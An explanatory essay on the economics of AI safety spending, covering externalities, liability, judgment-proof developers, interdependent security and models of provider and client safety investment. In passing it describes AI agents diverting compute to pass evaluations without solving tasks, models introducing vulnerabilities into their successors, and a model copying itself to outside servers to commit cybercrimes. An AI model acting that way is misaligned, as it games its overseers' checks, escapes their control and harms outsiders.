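# Who Benefits from AI Safety Features and How That Affects Investment in Them

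## Private and external benefits of a safety feature

A safety feature is a part of a product, or a step in making it, that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Examples include seat belts and the filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. The firm that makes the product usually pays for the feature, but the feature often protects other people. A seat belt protects people in the car. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when a collision is imminent, also protects people in the car ahead, and pedestrian AEB protects people on foot, who may never have bought a car.

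The external benefits of a safety feature are an example of what economists call an *externality*, an effect of an activity on people who have no part in the deal. This has become a practical issue for AI because a handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose models and largely decide for themselves how much to spend on *safeguards*, the technical and organisational measures that reduce the chance or size of harm from a model.

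The *private benefit* of a safety feature is the part of its benefit that goes to the developer paying for it. The *external benefit* is the part that goes to people or firms who don't compensate the developer for the feature. The *private share* is the private benefit divided by the total benefit. It lies between 0 and 1 as long as the feature makes nobody worse off. If the feature pushes harm onto others (*displacement*), the share can exceed 1. For example, a feature that is worth 12 units to its developer but does 5 units of harm to outsiders has a total benefit of 7 and a private share of about 1.7.

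Buyers do not quite fit these definitions. If a buyer values a feature at 8 and pays 5 extra for it, the 5 is private benefit. The buyer keeps the other 3, which is neither a gain to the developer nor a gain to an outsider, since the buyer is a paying party. That 3 still counts toward the total benefit and lowers the private share, just as a gain to a stranger would.

### Who gains, and how the gain gets back to the developer

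A safety feature can benefit the developer, the buyer, the user (often not the buyer, as when a hospital buys software that nurses use), rival firms, and *bystanders*, whom the product can harm although they neither buy nor use it. Only the developer decides whether to build the feature, so its decision depends on how much of the total benefit it captures.

The most direct way for a developer to gain from safety that benefits others is to charge more for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but the model company bears none of that harm directly. The company still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because the agencies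 value a safer one more and the access fee is negotiated. But bargaining splits the gain, so the company recovers only part of the value of its safety spending and may spend too little. This is close to the most favorable case for safety investment, since everyone harmed is a customer or a customer's customer, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

A safety feature can also benefit its developer by preventing accidents for which the developer would have owed damages. This benefit is limited to what a court would have made the developer pay, and to what the developer owns. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it can be to trace an AI-related harm to a particular design choice, with responsibility spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. A safety feature can also lower the developer's insurance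 premiums, provided the insurer can see the feature and prices it. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, has the capacity to cover. An insurer that caps its payout has no reason to give a discount for preventing losses above the cap.

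Safety measures can help or hurt a developer's reputation. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic now tells investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or forgo purchases. The refusal may also have won it some customers, so it is hard to tell whether the net effect is positive or negative. A developer can also spend on safety to avoid penalties or prevent stricter rules. Rivals share much of that benefit, because a new law would normally have applied to them too.

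Finally, the developer itself may be harmed. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do an increasing amount of its research, and the company warns that misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developers' intentions) could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into future models. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) presents an economic model of this kind of exposure. In the model, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without solving the underlying problem. The firm's owner bears the lost output and would like to prevent it. But diversion across the economy also raises the probability of a common loss that hits everybody, and each owner takes that probability as given because one firm's contribution to it is negligible.

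With only two firms, each firm's contribution is no longer negligible, but part of the problem remains. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a disaster that permanently ends both competitors' profits, so each firm's caution also protects its rival. If the two firms earn the same, a firm that considers only its own profits ignores half of the pair's potential loss and all of the losses to everyone else.

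A developer may care about outsiders without getting anything back. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. This requirement gives the external benefit of a safety feature some weight in the company's decisions without adding to the private benefit. Whether it changes those decisions depends on how much weight the external benefit gets.

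### A worked example

Suppose a feature costs 10 and yields 30 in total, in any unit of money. It is plainly worth building, with a net gain of 20. A developer that receives 12 of the 30 builds it and comes out 2 ahead. A developer that receives 4 would lose 6, so it does not build the feature, and the net gain of 20 never appears. The threshold private share is the cost divided by the total benefit, 10/30 or one third. (A developer that receives 4 but also cares about the other 26 would build the feature if it valued each unit of other people's gain at 0.23 or more of its own.)

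AI safety work often takes computing power that a developer could use for something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats a developer's chips as a fixed stock at any moment, divided among serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Its reference case assumes a split of 45, 50 and 5 percent. A chip that moves into safety research stops earning money or stops advancing the next model. The developer gives up less when safety research also makes models more capable, as it sometimes does, and that side effect is itself a private benefit.

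Most safety spending is not all-or-nothing, so let the amount vary. Write *s* for spending and suppose the total benefit is 20√*s*, which means that each further unit of spending helps, but less than the one before. Society's net gain is 20√*s* − *s*. It is largest where one more unit of spending brings exactly one more unit of benefit:

10/√*s* = 1, so *s* = 100.

At that point the total benefit is 200 and the net gain 100. A developer with a private share of 0.25 maximises 0.25 × 20√*s* − *s* instead:

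2.5/√*s* = 1, so *s* = 6.25.

The developer captures a quarter of the benefit and spends a sixteenth of the best amount. The loss to society is proportionally smaller than the gap in spending because the first units of spending do the most good. Total benefit is 50 and the net gain is 43.75, a bit under half of the largest possible net gain. The developer stops at 6.25 because one more unit of spending would bring a benefit of 4, of which it would receive only 1.

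The figure of one sixteenth depends on the assumption that benefit grows with the square root of spending. If returns diminish faster, so that benefit grows with the fourth root of spending, the same developer spends about 16 percent of the best amount. The developer spends less than the best amount in every such case, as long as returns diminish smoothly and its share of the benefit is below 1. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) contains the same argument for investment in tests that validly measure what AI systems can do, where a producer that captures only a fraction of a valid test's social value invests less than a social planner would.

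### When an external benefit changes nothing

A safety feature with a large external benefit may not need a subsidy or a law, because the developer may build it for the private benefit alone. In the earlier example, the developer receives a benefit of 12 and bystanders receive 18 without paying anything. The developer builds the feature even though most of the benefit goes to others. Paying it a further 5 would transfer money without making anyone safer.

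Buchanan and Stubblebine made this point more generally in *Externality* (1962). They called an external effect *inframarginal* when small changes in the activity, from the level the acting party has chosen, make no difference to the outsider. An effect needs correction only if some change in the activity would leave the outsider better off even after fully compensating the acting party. Showing that outsiders gain is therefore not enough to show that correction is needed.

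For a feature that a developer either builds or does not, there are four possibilities:

| Cost | Total benefit | Private benefit | Does the developer build it? | Is it worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 30 | 4 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | No | No |
| 10 | 7 | 12 | Yes | No |

Apart from the displacement case in the bottom row, the split between private and external benefits matters only for features that are worth building but unprofitable for the developer. How many AI safeguards fit that description is an empirical question. A low private share of the benefits doesn't show that a safeguard is unprofitable, because a cheap one can still earn back its cost.

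The inframarginal argument is much weaker when spending can vary. A developer may build a filter for its own reasons and then stop improving it long before outsiders would want it to. Its incentive to continue depends on its share of the *next* unit of benefit, which can be far below its average share. Reputation might work this way, with developers getting much credit for having a safeguard and little for making it twice as good. Outsiders could in principle offer to pay for the improvement, but the potential victims of a misused AI model are millions of strangers who do not know which of them would be harmed.

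### Three AI cases and public goods

Fewer wrong answers mostly benefit paying users, who can notice the improvement and pay for it. Refusing to help with a biological weapon mostly benefits people whom an attack might have harmed and who will never know about it, while the user who asked sees a worse product. Published safety research benefits anyone who can read it, including the developer's competitors.

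There is some evidence for the weapons risk. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models have shown capabilities that "could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons.

Published research comes close to what economists call a *public good*. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, uses the standard classification of goods by whether they are *rivalrous* (one person's use leaves less for others) and *excludable* (the supplier can keep people out). Oil is a private good because it is both. Ocean fish are rivalrous, but it is hard to stop people from catching them. A satellite network is excludable but not rivalrous, since the operator can lock out anyone who does not pay, but one more subscriber takes nothing from the others.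 A stable climate is a public good because it is neither rivalrous nor excludable. Under James Buchanan's strict definition in *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, a pure public good is equally available to every member of the relevant community.

Public goods are prone to *free-riding*, in which each party hopes to benefit from what others pay for, so too little is funded overall. *Position* (2025), which proposes that frontier developers release small open versions of their models, draws on Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that invention has the same problem because others can copy ideas, so private actors invest less in it than society would like. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that safety research has large upfront fixed costs, and suggests that the combination leaves exploratory work in particular undersupplied.

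Research becomes a public good only when the developer publishes it. Secret research is excludable, and the developer can use it to sell a better product. Publishing a method therefore increases the total benefit but can reduce the developer's share of it. There can also be good reasons not to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety advances also advance capabilities, so sharing them may spread the risk. Free-riding is not inevitable, because a party with a large enough stake may pay for a public good alone and let the others benefit, as in the inframarginal case.

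### The claim and the sceptical reply

Bengio and colleagues write that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in reducing them. One of their examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victim suffers harms that the maker of the image generator does not. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) had already made the stronger claim that AI developers generally do underinvest in safety, and called this a market failure.

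These are different statements, and inferring one from the other requires evidence. Low spending on safety would fit the claim equally as well as it would fit a race in which firms skimp on everything that delays a release, including protections their own customers want.

A sceptic can argue that AI is not unusual here, since cars, chemicals and electricity also harmed outsiders. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in Derek Thompson's summary, that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI needs an economics of its own, but it is a weak defence of leaving developers alone, because those earlier technologies became safer when regulation arrived.

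The sceptic has a better argument about the worst risks. If advanced AI could kill everyone, it would kill the developers too, so they hardly need a subsidy to avoid that. This is partly right. Suppose the feature that costs 10 prevents harm worth 30,000 instead of 30. The threshold share drops to one in three thousand, and a developer that would itself lose only 12 still builds the feature. But because the developer weighs only its own losses, it would turn down a further measure that costs 15 and saves it another 12, even if that measure saved everyone else thousands.

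Ignorance is a rival explanation. Developers may misjudge what their systems will do over the coming decades, and they would then act unwisely even if all the harm fell on them. The remedy in that case would be better knowledge of the risks, whereas an external harm calls for a tax, a liability rule or something with a similar effect. Unlike externalities, ignorance alone would lead developers to neglect harms to their own customers as much as harms to strangers, if they understood both equally badly.

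## Economic theory of safety investment when others share the gain

Economists usually analyse accidents with a model that Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987). A firm spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care is the one that makes spending plus expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, as small as possible. Suppose that *h* is 100 and the firm has three options:

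| Spending on care | Probability of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5% | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | 4% | 4 | 10 |

Moderate care is best because spending 3 units on safety prevents 5 units of expected harm, while spending another 3 prevents only 1 more. Whether the firm chooses moderate care depends on who would be harmed.

### Customers and bystanders

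In a *product accident* the victim is a customer. Suppose the product costs 20 to make, before any spending on care, and competition keeps the price equal to total cost. A buyer who knows the risks adds the expected harm to the price, which gives 30 for the careless version, 28 for the moderately careful one and 30 for the most careful. The moderately careful firm gets the sale, even if courts never award damages.

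In a *third-party accident* the victim is a bystander. Buyers now compare only the prices of 20, 23 and 26, and pick the cheapest. The bystander would pay 3 to avoid 5 of expected harm, but takes no part in the sale. Liability can correct this. Under *strict liability* the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, so its costs become 30, 28 and 30, and it chooses moderate care again.

The size of an accident does not determine who is harmed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives the example of a coding agent that introduces a bug into a client's core platform and causes widespread shutdowns. This catastrophe is still a product accident, and the client has a strong reason to pay for a more reliable agent. By contrast, a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits cybercrimes harms people who are not the developer's customers.

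Liability also changes how much of a product people buy. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it took less care than it should have. A firm that spends 3 on care owes nothing, sells at 23 and leaves bystanders with 5 of expected harm. Strict liability raises the price to 28, so someone who values the product at 25 no longer buys it. Losing that sale is the right outcome if the harm is the only effect on outsiders. But if the product also brings outsiders a benefit of 5 that the seller cannot charge for, the right price is 23. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose AI models partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

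### The case against product liability

If informed customers already pay for safety, a right to sue may add little. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argued that for many widely sold products the right to sue costs more than it is worth. Firms that sell dangerous products lose customers, regulators set safety standards for things like cars and drugs, and insurance already covers many victims' losses. The case for liability therefore depends on how much safety it adds. Researchers had studied several widely sold products and found no measurable increase in safety from liability for any of them. Victims and firms together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that victims receive.

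Polinsky and Shavell's argument holds even if courts apply the law without bias and measure damages correctly. They did not propose an immediate change in the law, and they thought liability more useful for products that are not widely sold, because faults in those products attract less attention. Their scepticism did not extend to liability for harm to strangers. When an oil spill ruins a fishery or a chemical factory explodes next to somebody's home, the victims are not the firm's customers, so the firm loses no sales to them and the case for liability is stronger.

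Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that the evidence came nowhere near showing that product liability is useless, and they also defended it as a way for injured people to hold a manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell had deliberately left fairness out of their calculation, so the two sides partly disagree about the purpose of the law.

The economic part of the dispute depends on how much buyers know. Suppose buyers in the example above think every risk is half its true size. The careless product now seems to cost them 25 and the moderately careful one 25.5, so they choose the careless one. If they cannot tell the two apart, no firm can charge extra for care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research in which care tends to fall further below the best level when buyers can see less of a product's safety. Reputation can make up for some of the missing information, but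 less well as competition increases.

Polinsky and Shavell argue that people quickly learn about the dangers of widely sold products. That seems right for a car with bad brakes but less convincing for a chatbot that gives a wrong answer, since the user may never discover the mistake.

Product liability could reduce safety. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* points out that a new product may be safer than the one it replaces but pose new kinds of risk. If courts treat unfamiliar risks more harshly, firms have less reason to introduce such products.

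### Harm larger than the firm

Liability protects bystanders only if the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when it cannot. A firm is *judgment-proof* when the harm it may cause exceeds its assets, which are the most a court can collect.

Suppose the same accident causes harm of 100, but the firm has assets of only 50. Under strict liability, a careless firm faces a 10% chance of losing 50, an expected cost of 5. Moderate care costs 3 and leaves a 5% chance of losing 50, for a total expected cost of 5.5, so the firm doesn't take it. Moderate care would save the firm money only if its assets exceeded 60.

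A negligence rule can lead firms with fewer assets to take care than strict liability can. Under negligence, a firm that takes moderate care owes nothing, so it compares a certain cost of 3 with an expected loss of a tenth of its assets, and it takes care if it owns more than 30. Shavell found more generally that negligence still works at asset levels where strict liability has begun to fail.

The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed an effect in the other direction. Money that a nearly insolvent firm spends on care is money that its victims might otherwise have collected, which makes care cheaper for the firm. But this effect is small for rare catastrophes, because the catastrophe probably won't happen and the firm will then keep whatever it does not spend.

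Large firms are judgment-proof only against very large harms, but AI might cause harms of that size. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the AI policy writer Dean Ball, in which a malicious actor uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. Ball put Anthropic's value at $800 billion, so the company could pay at most 16% of the damage. He concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid catastrophes if doing so has real costs today.

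The 16% was out of date within months. Fortune's *Anthropic raises $65 billion at record $965 billion valuation* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion by late May. In October, Katie Couric Media's *Anthropic's Record $2 Trillion Stock Market Listing Highlights the Growing Risks* (2026) put the planned listing at $2 trillion. Those values would cover about 8%, 19% and 40% of Ball's $5 trillion. A developer becomes less judgment-proof as it grows, provided the damage its models could do doesn't grow as quickly.

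Market value also overstates what victims could collect, since much of it would vanish after a catastrophe. The harm could also exceed $5 trillion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a $2 trillion company could pay an eighth of that. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* observes that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

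Baker thinks Ball was right about the structure of the problem but understated the company's incentive to invest in safety. He supposes that an $800 billion company fails once claims reach $400 billion, and that the $5 trillion disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Society's expected loss is $500 million and the company's is $40 million, or 8% of it. Baker then assumes that each dollar of safety spending removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The company would spend $13.3 million, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million. The company therefore spends 38% of the best amount while bearing only 8% of the loss, because the first dollars remove enough risk to be worth spending even for a company with a small stake. With the company spending $13.3 million, society's expected loss is still about $109 million.

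Baker's calculation concerns measures that make a disaster less likely. The incentive to make a disaster smaller is weaker. If a safeguard cut the damage from an attack from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, society would save $4 trillion, but a company with Baker's $400 billion limit would be bankrupt either way. The company would therefore have no financial reason to build the safeguard, however cheap, unless customers or someone else paid for it.

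### When one firm's safety depends on another's

A firm's risk can also depend on what other firms do. An airline that screens its passengers' luggage can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. Kunreuther and Heal (2003) analysed this problem as a game in *Interdependent Security*.

Take two firms, each of which would lose 1,000 in a disaster. An unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of bringing a disaster on itself and a 0.3 chance of passing one on to the other firm. Protection costs 170. It removes both of those risks but does nothing about danger arriving from the other firm. A disaster can ruin a firm only once. Each firm's expected cost, including protection, is then:

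| | The other firm protects | The other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 170 | 470 |
| This firm does not | 200 | 440 |

The 440 is the expected direct loss of 200, plus a 0.3 chance of losing 1,000 in the 80% of cases where the firm has not already caused its own disaster. If the other firm protects, protection saves this firm 200 and is worth its cost of 170. If the other firm does not, protection saves only 140, which is less than it costs, because the other firm still has a 30% chance of causing a disaster here.

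There are therefore two *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone. Either both firms protect and pay 170 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 440. Protection saves the buyer 140 and the other firm 240 if the other firm is unprotected, or 200 and 300 if it is protected. The total saving is well above the price of 170 in both cases, but the buyer gets only 37 to 40% of it.

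At a cost below 140, both firms would protect themselves whatever the other did, and the external benefit would not affect their decisions. Between 140 and 200, each firm needs only to be confident that the other will protect, since neither gains by breaking a promise to do so. Between 200 and 440, both would be better off if both protected, but each would rather leave it to the other, so a promise is not enough and they need a contract or a regulator to enforce it.

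Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a firm's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected firms rises. If each unprotected firm independently adds a 0.3 chance of contamination, protection is worth 140 to a firm with one unprotected neighbour, 34 with five and less than 6 with ten.

A small intervention may be enough to move firms out of the bad equilibrium. A companion paper, *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003), works out when a change by some firms *tips* the rest into following. In the two-firm example, a subsidy of slightly more than 30 would persuade one firm to protect whatever the other did. The other would then follow without a subsidy, and their combined expected cost would fall from 880 to 340. The subsidy wouldn't have to be permanent. As *At Risk* in Wharton Magazine explains, once every airline is checking its baggage thoroughly,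 none has a reason to stop.

According to *Systemic Cyber Risk* (Athey, Gandal and Moore, 2026), organisations have better cyber defences of their own than they used to, but greater exposure to systemic events has more than cancelled out the improvement. Many of them depend on the same few products, which attackers have strong reasons to target. In the game, a higher chance of contamination makes a firm's own protection less valuable. When the other firm is unprotected, raising that chance from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the most a firm would pay for protection from 140 to 100.

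### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Who free-rides depends on how individual efforts combine. Hal Varian compared three cases in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), building on work by Jack Hirshleifer. Protection may depend on everyone's *total effort*, the *weakest link* (the lowest effort) or the *best shot* (the highest effort).

Suppose that a level of protection *E* is worth 20√*E* to firm A and 8√*E* to firm B, and that a unit of effort costs 1. On its own, A would choose 100 and B would choose 16. Together they behave as follows:

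| Protection depends on | What the firms do | Best for the two together | Who free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A supplies 100, B nothing | 196 in total | B |
| Weakest link | At most 16 each | 49 each | Neither, but B holds A back |
| Best shot | A supplies 100, B nothing | 196 from one firm | B |

In the total-effort case, the firm with the most to gain relative to its cost does all the work. B contributes nothing because A's investment already gives it more protection than it would have bought for itself. The best-shot case has the same outcome here, although a small contribution from B would be wasted instead of adding to A's. Two similar firms in a best-shot case might each wait for the other or duplicate each other's work.

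The weakest-link case is like an island where each landowner maintains a stretch of the dike. Owner A gains nothing from building its stretch higher than owner B's, so B's lack of interest limits the protection of both. But A would be willing to pay for part of B's stretch.

Adding firms helps when the strongest effort by any one firm protects everyone (a "best shot"), because a larger group is more likely to include a firm that cares a great deal about safety. It hurts when protection depends on the firm that does the least (a "weakest link"), because a larger group is also more likely to include one that hardly cares. Published AI safety research looks more like a best shot, since one good method can serve every developer. Preventing misuse looks more like a weakest link if attackers can switch to the least guarded model.

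### How much spending is worthwhile

Even a firm that bears all of a loss should not spend the whole expected loss on preventing it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, 2002) studies a firm that can spend money to make a security breach less likely. It examines two broad classes of formulas relating spending to the probability of a breach. In both, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss.

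The formula is easiest to derive when each unit of spending removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk, as in Baker's example and in Gordon and Loeb's second class. Let *L* be the expected loss without any spending. Spending *z* lowers it to *Le*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The firm stops when another unit of spending prevents exactly one more unit of expected loss:

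*kLe*^(−*kz*) = 1, so *z* = ln(*kL*)/*k*.

As a fraction of the expected loss, this spending is ln(*kL*)/(*kL*), which peaks at 1/*e* (about 37%) when *kL* equals *e*. If *kL* is below 1, the firm spends nothing. Both of Baker's figures are below this maximum. The company spends 33% of its own expected loss, and the best amount for society is 7% of the much larger total loss.

The ceiling on spending depends on the model's assumptions. In 2006, Jan Willemson constructed a breach function for which the best spending reaches half of the expected loss, and he showed that slightly looser assumptions allow it to reach almost all of the loss. For example, a single indivisible measure that costs 90 and completely removes an expected loss of 100 is worth buying.

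Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added external losses in 2015. If a breach has an expected cost of 100 to the firm and another 300 to outsiders, the ceiling on worthwhile spending rises from 37 to 147. This does not mean that the firm should spend 147, or that it should spend four times as much as before. With the formula above, the gap between what the firm spends and what it should spend depends heavily on how effective the spending is:

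| Remaining risk removed by the first unit of spending | The firm's choice | Best amount for society | Firm's choice as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0 | 142 | 0% |
| 2.7% | 37 | 88 | 42% |
| 63% | 4.6 | 6.0 | 77% |

The firm bears a quarter of the loss in every row. It neglects expensive measures that work slowly and invests fairly close to the best amount in cheap ones that work well. In the earlier worked example, where benefits grew with the square root of spending, a developer with a private share of a quarter spent about 6% of the best amount. A low private share is therefore a reason to expect underinvestment, but a poor guide to how large it will be.

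### When markets supply enough safety, or too much

Private bargaining can remove the problem. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will find the cheapest way to deal with a harm, whoever is legally responsible for it. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* uses the example of a steam train whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. The fires cost 30 a year, a spark guard would cost the railway 10, and planting clover, which burns less easily, would cost the farmer 6. If the railway is not liable, the farmer will plant clover at their own expense. If the railway is liable, it can pay the farmer between 6 and 10 to plant the clover.

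A bargain of this kind is plausible between two airlines, or between a few AI developers that could each ruin the others. It is much harder with millions of bystanders, and impossible with people not yet born. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) lists such effects on later generations among the reasons existing institutions probably underinvest in reducing extinction risk.

Competition can also lead firms to spend too much on safety. A firm that makes its product safer may take customers from its rivals, and society doesn't gain from the profit that moves with them. Suppose a feature costs 10 and is worth 8 to buyers, who pay 5 extra for it, so it is not worth building. If it also shifts 6 of profit from a rival to the developer, the developer receives 11 and builds it anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarises research that finds a threshold in how similar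 buyers consider the products. This *business-stealing* can push care above the best level when buyers see the products as close substitutes, but care tends to be too low when they see them as very different.

Business-stealing occurs only when buyers notice a safety feature and care about it. It can explain why developers spend too much on the features customers compare when choosing a chatbot. It gives developers little reason to protect bystanders, and if the safety budget is fixed, it may divert money from protecting them. Competition can also reduce spending on customers' safety if safety research has a large fixed cost, because a firm with more rivals has fewer sales over which to recover that cost.

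A more general objection comes from *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. It argues that an externality is "not sufficient to infer a market failure". It concludes that the alleged failures in cybersecurity are at least much smaller than they first appear, and that naive regulation could do more harm than good.

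The logical point is correct, and Buchanan and Stubblebine made much the same one in 1962. It fits the bottom row of the last table well, where outsiders bear three quarters of the loss and the firm still does most of what it should. It does not fit the top row, where the firm spends nothing on protection that is worth 142. Deciding which row a particular AI safeguard belongs in would require knowing how much risk the next unit of spending removes, and nobody has good measurements of that for the rarest and largest harms.

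## Models of AI developers' safety choices

In the standard accident model, one firm decides how much care to take. AI developers face a more complicated choice because they sell to businesses that can add their own safeguards, release products whose dangers nobody has measured, and compete to be first. Economists have modelled each of these situations, mostly since 2025.

### A provider and its client firms

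Tsoy's model of a language-model provider and its competing clients, such as travel agencies, has four steps. The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then bargains with each client over the access fee. Next, each client decides how much safety data of its own to add. Finally, the clients compete for customers.

Accidents raise a client's costs. The cost of each unit that the client sells is

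*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the amount of safety data behind the client's version of the model. The cost *a* would remain even with unlimited data, *b* is the extra cost when *N* is 1, and *β* sets how fast more data reduces that extra cost. If *b* is 8 and *β* is 1, doubling the data from 2 to 4 cuts the extra cost from 4 to 2. Gordon and Loeb used a formula of the same form for security breaches.

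The total *N* combines *k* units of the client's own data with *n* units of the provider's:

*N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*.

The exponent *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general-purpose data transfers to a client's business. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 units of provider data are worth only 10 units of a client's own data, but they benefit every client.

Each client aims for a certain total and collects whatever the provider has not supplied. As long as clients are still collecting, more provider data saves them work without changing the total. If a unit of data costs a client *λ*, then *m* clients together save *mλn*^*ρ*. With a subscription fee, the provider recovers a fraction *φ* of that saving, where *φ* is its bargaining power. If its own data costs *λₚ* per unit, it chooses *n* to maximise

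*φmλn*^*ρ* − *λₚn*, which gives *n* = (*φmρλ*/*λₚ*)^(1/(1−*ρ*)).

The same formula without *φ* gives the amount that would maximise the combined profits of the provider and its clients. The provider therefore collects a fraction *φ*^(1/(1−*ρ*)) of that amount, which is one quarter if *φ* and *ρ* are both 0.5. This is the same arithmetic as in the first worked example, with bargaining power in place of the private share.

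Suppose there are 40 clients, data costs everyone 1 per unit, and each client wants a total of 30. Ignoring the small amount of safety that the model has before any extra training, the outcomes are:

| | Provider's own choice | Best for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Data the provider collects | 100 | 400 |
| Value of that data to each client, in units of its own | 10 | 20 |
| Data each client adds | 20 | 10 |
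| Total behind each chatbot | 30 | 30 |
| Total spending on data | 900 | 800 |

The provider does only a quarter of the safety work it should, but the chatbots are just as safe because each of the 40 clients does the rest. The industry spends an extra 100 because the provider could have done that work once for all of them. The chatbots are less safe only if the best plan is for the provider to do so much that clients need to add nothing, and the provider does less than that.

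The fee structure also matters. A fee for each token (a short piece of text that the model processes) makes every sale more expensive for the client, which then sells less. In the example, if the clients' products are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), a provider that charges this way collects about 15% of the best amount instead of 25%.

Clients, by contrast, may invest more than is good for the industry, because a client with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals (the business-stealing effect). With five clients, the same substitutability and a *β* of 1, each client aims for 53% more safety data than would maximise the industry's profits. When buyers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful products are also counted, the same five clients aim for about 3% less than the best amount. With eight or more clients, they would exceed it.

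Even that broader standard, Tsoy's main welfare measure, leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, and the model leaves out catastrophes altogether. A travel agency could therefore "overinvest" in safety by this measure while its chatbot did more harm to customers than the agency saved by not preventing it.

Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard never lowers investment. In the example, a required total of 25 would change nothing, because clients already want 30. If the requirement were 40, each client would add 30 units instead of 20 and the provider would still collect 100. By contrast, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari had found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) that a weak safety rule can make the product less safe than no rule at all. Their model has one provider and one client.

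Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Bargaining probably matters more. In Tsoy's model, the fee rewards the provider for work that clients would otherwise have to do, so a stricter rule for clients gives the provider no reason to do less. Without that reward, a provider could cut its own spending and leave the client to meet the standard. But Tsoy changed several assumptions at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one matters most. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and finds that a very strict standard could lead clients to stop using the language model or could drive the provider out of the market.

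### Releasing a product with unknown dangers

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that must decide whether to release a product before anyone knows how harmful it is. Harm to users lowers the price they will pay, so the developer takes it into account. The developer considers harm to the public only to the extent that it is harmed itself, as one member of the public. Suppose a licence sells for 10 and harms each of 1,000 people by 0.05. The total harm is 50 for a gain of 10, but the developer bears only 0.05 of that harm, so it sells the licence.

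The developer can also test the product on a limited number of users, learn something about the harm, and then decide whether to release it widely. It does this voluntarily only when its own expected loss makes an immediate full release unattractive. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example. Their model implies that developers will restrict releases less often than would be best for society.

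The textbook remedy is a *Pigouvian tax*, which charges the developer for the harm it does to others. If the government collects the tax after the harm happens, a developer without enough assets to pay it in full has too little reason to be careful, just as under liability.

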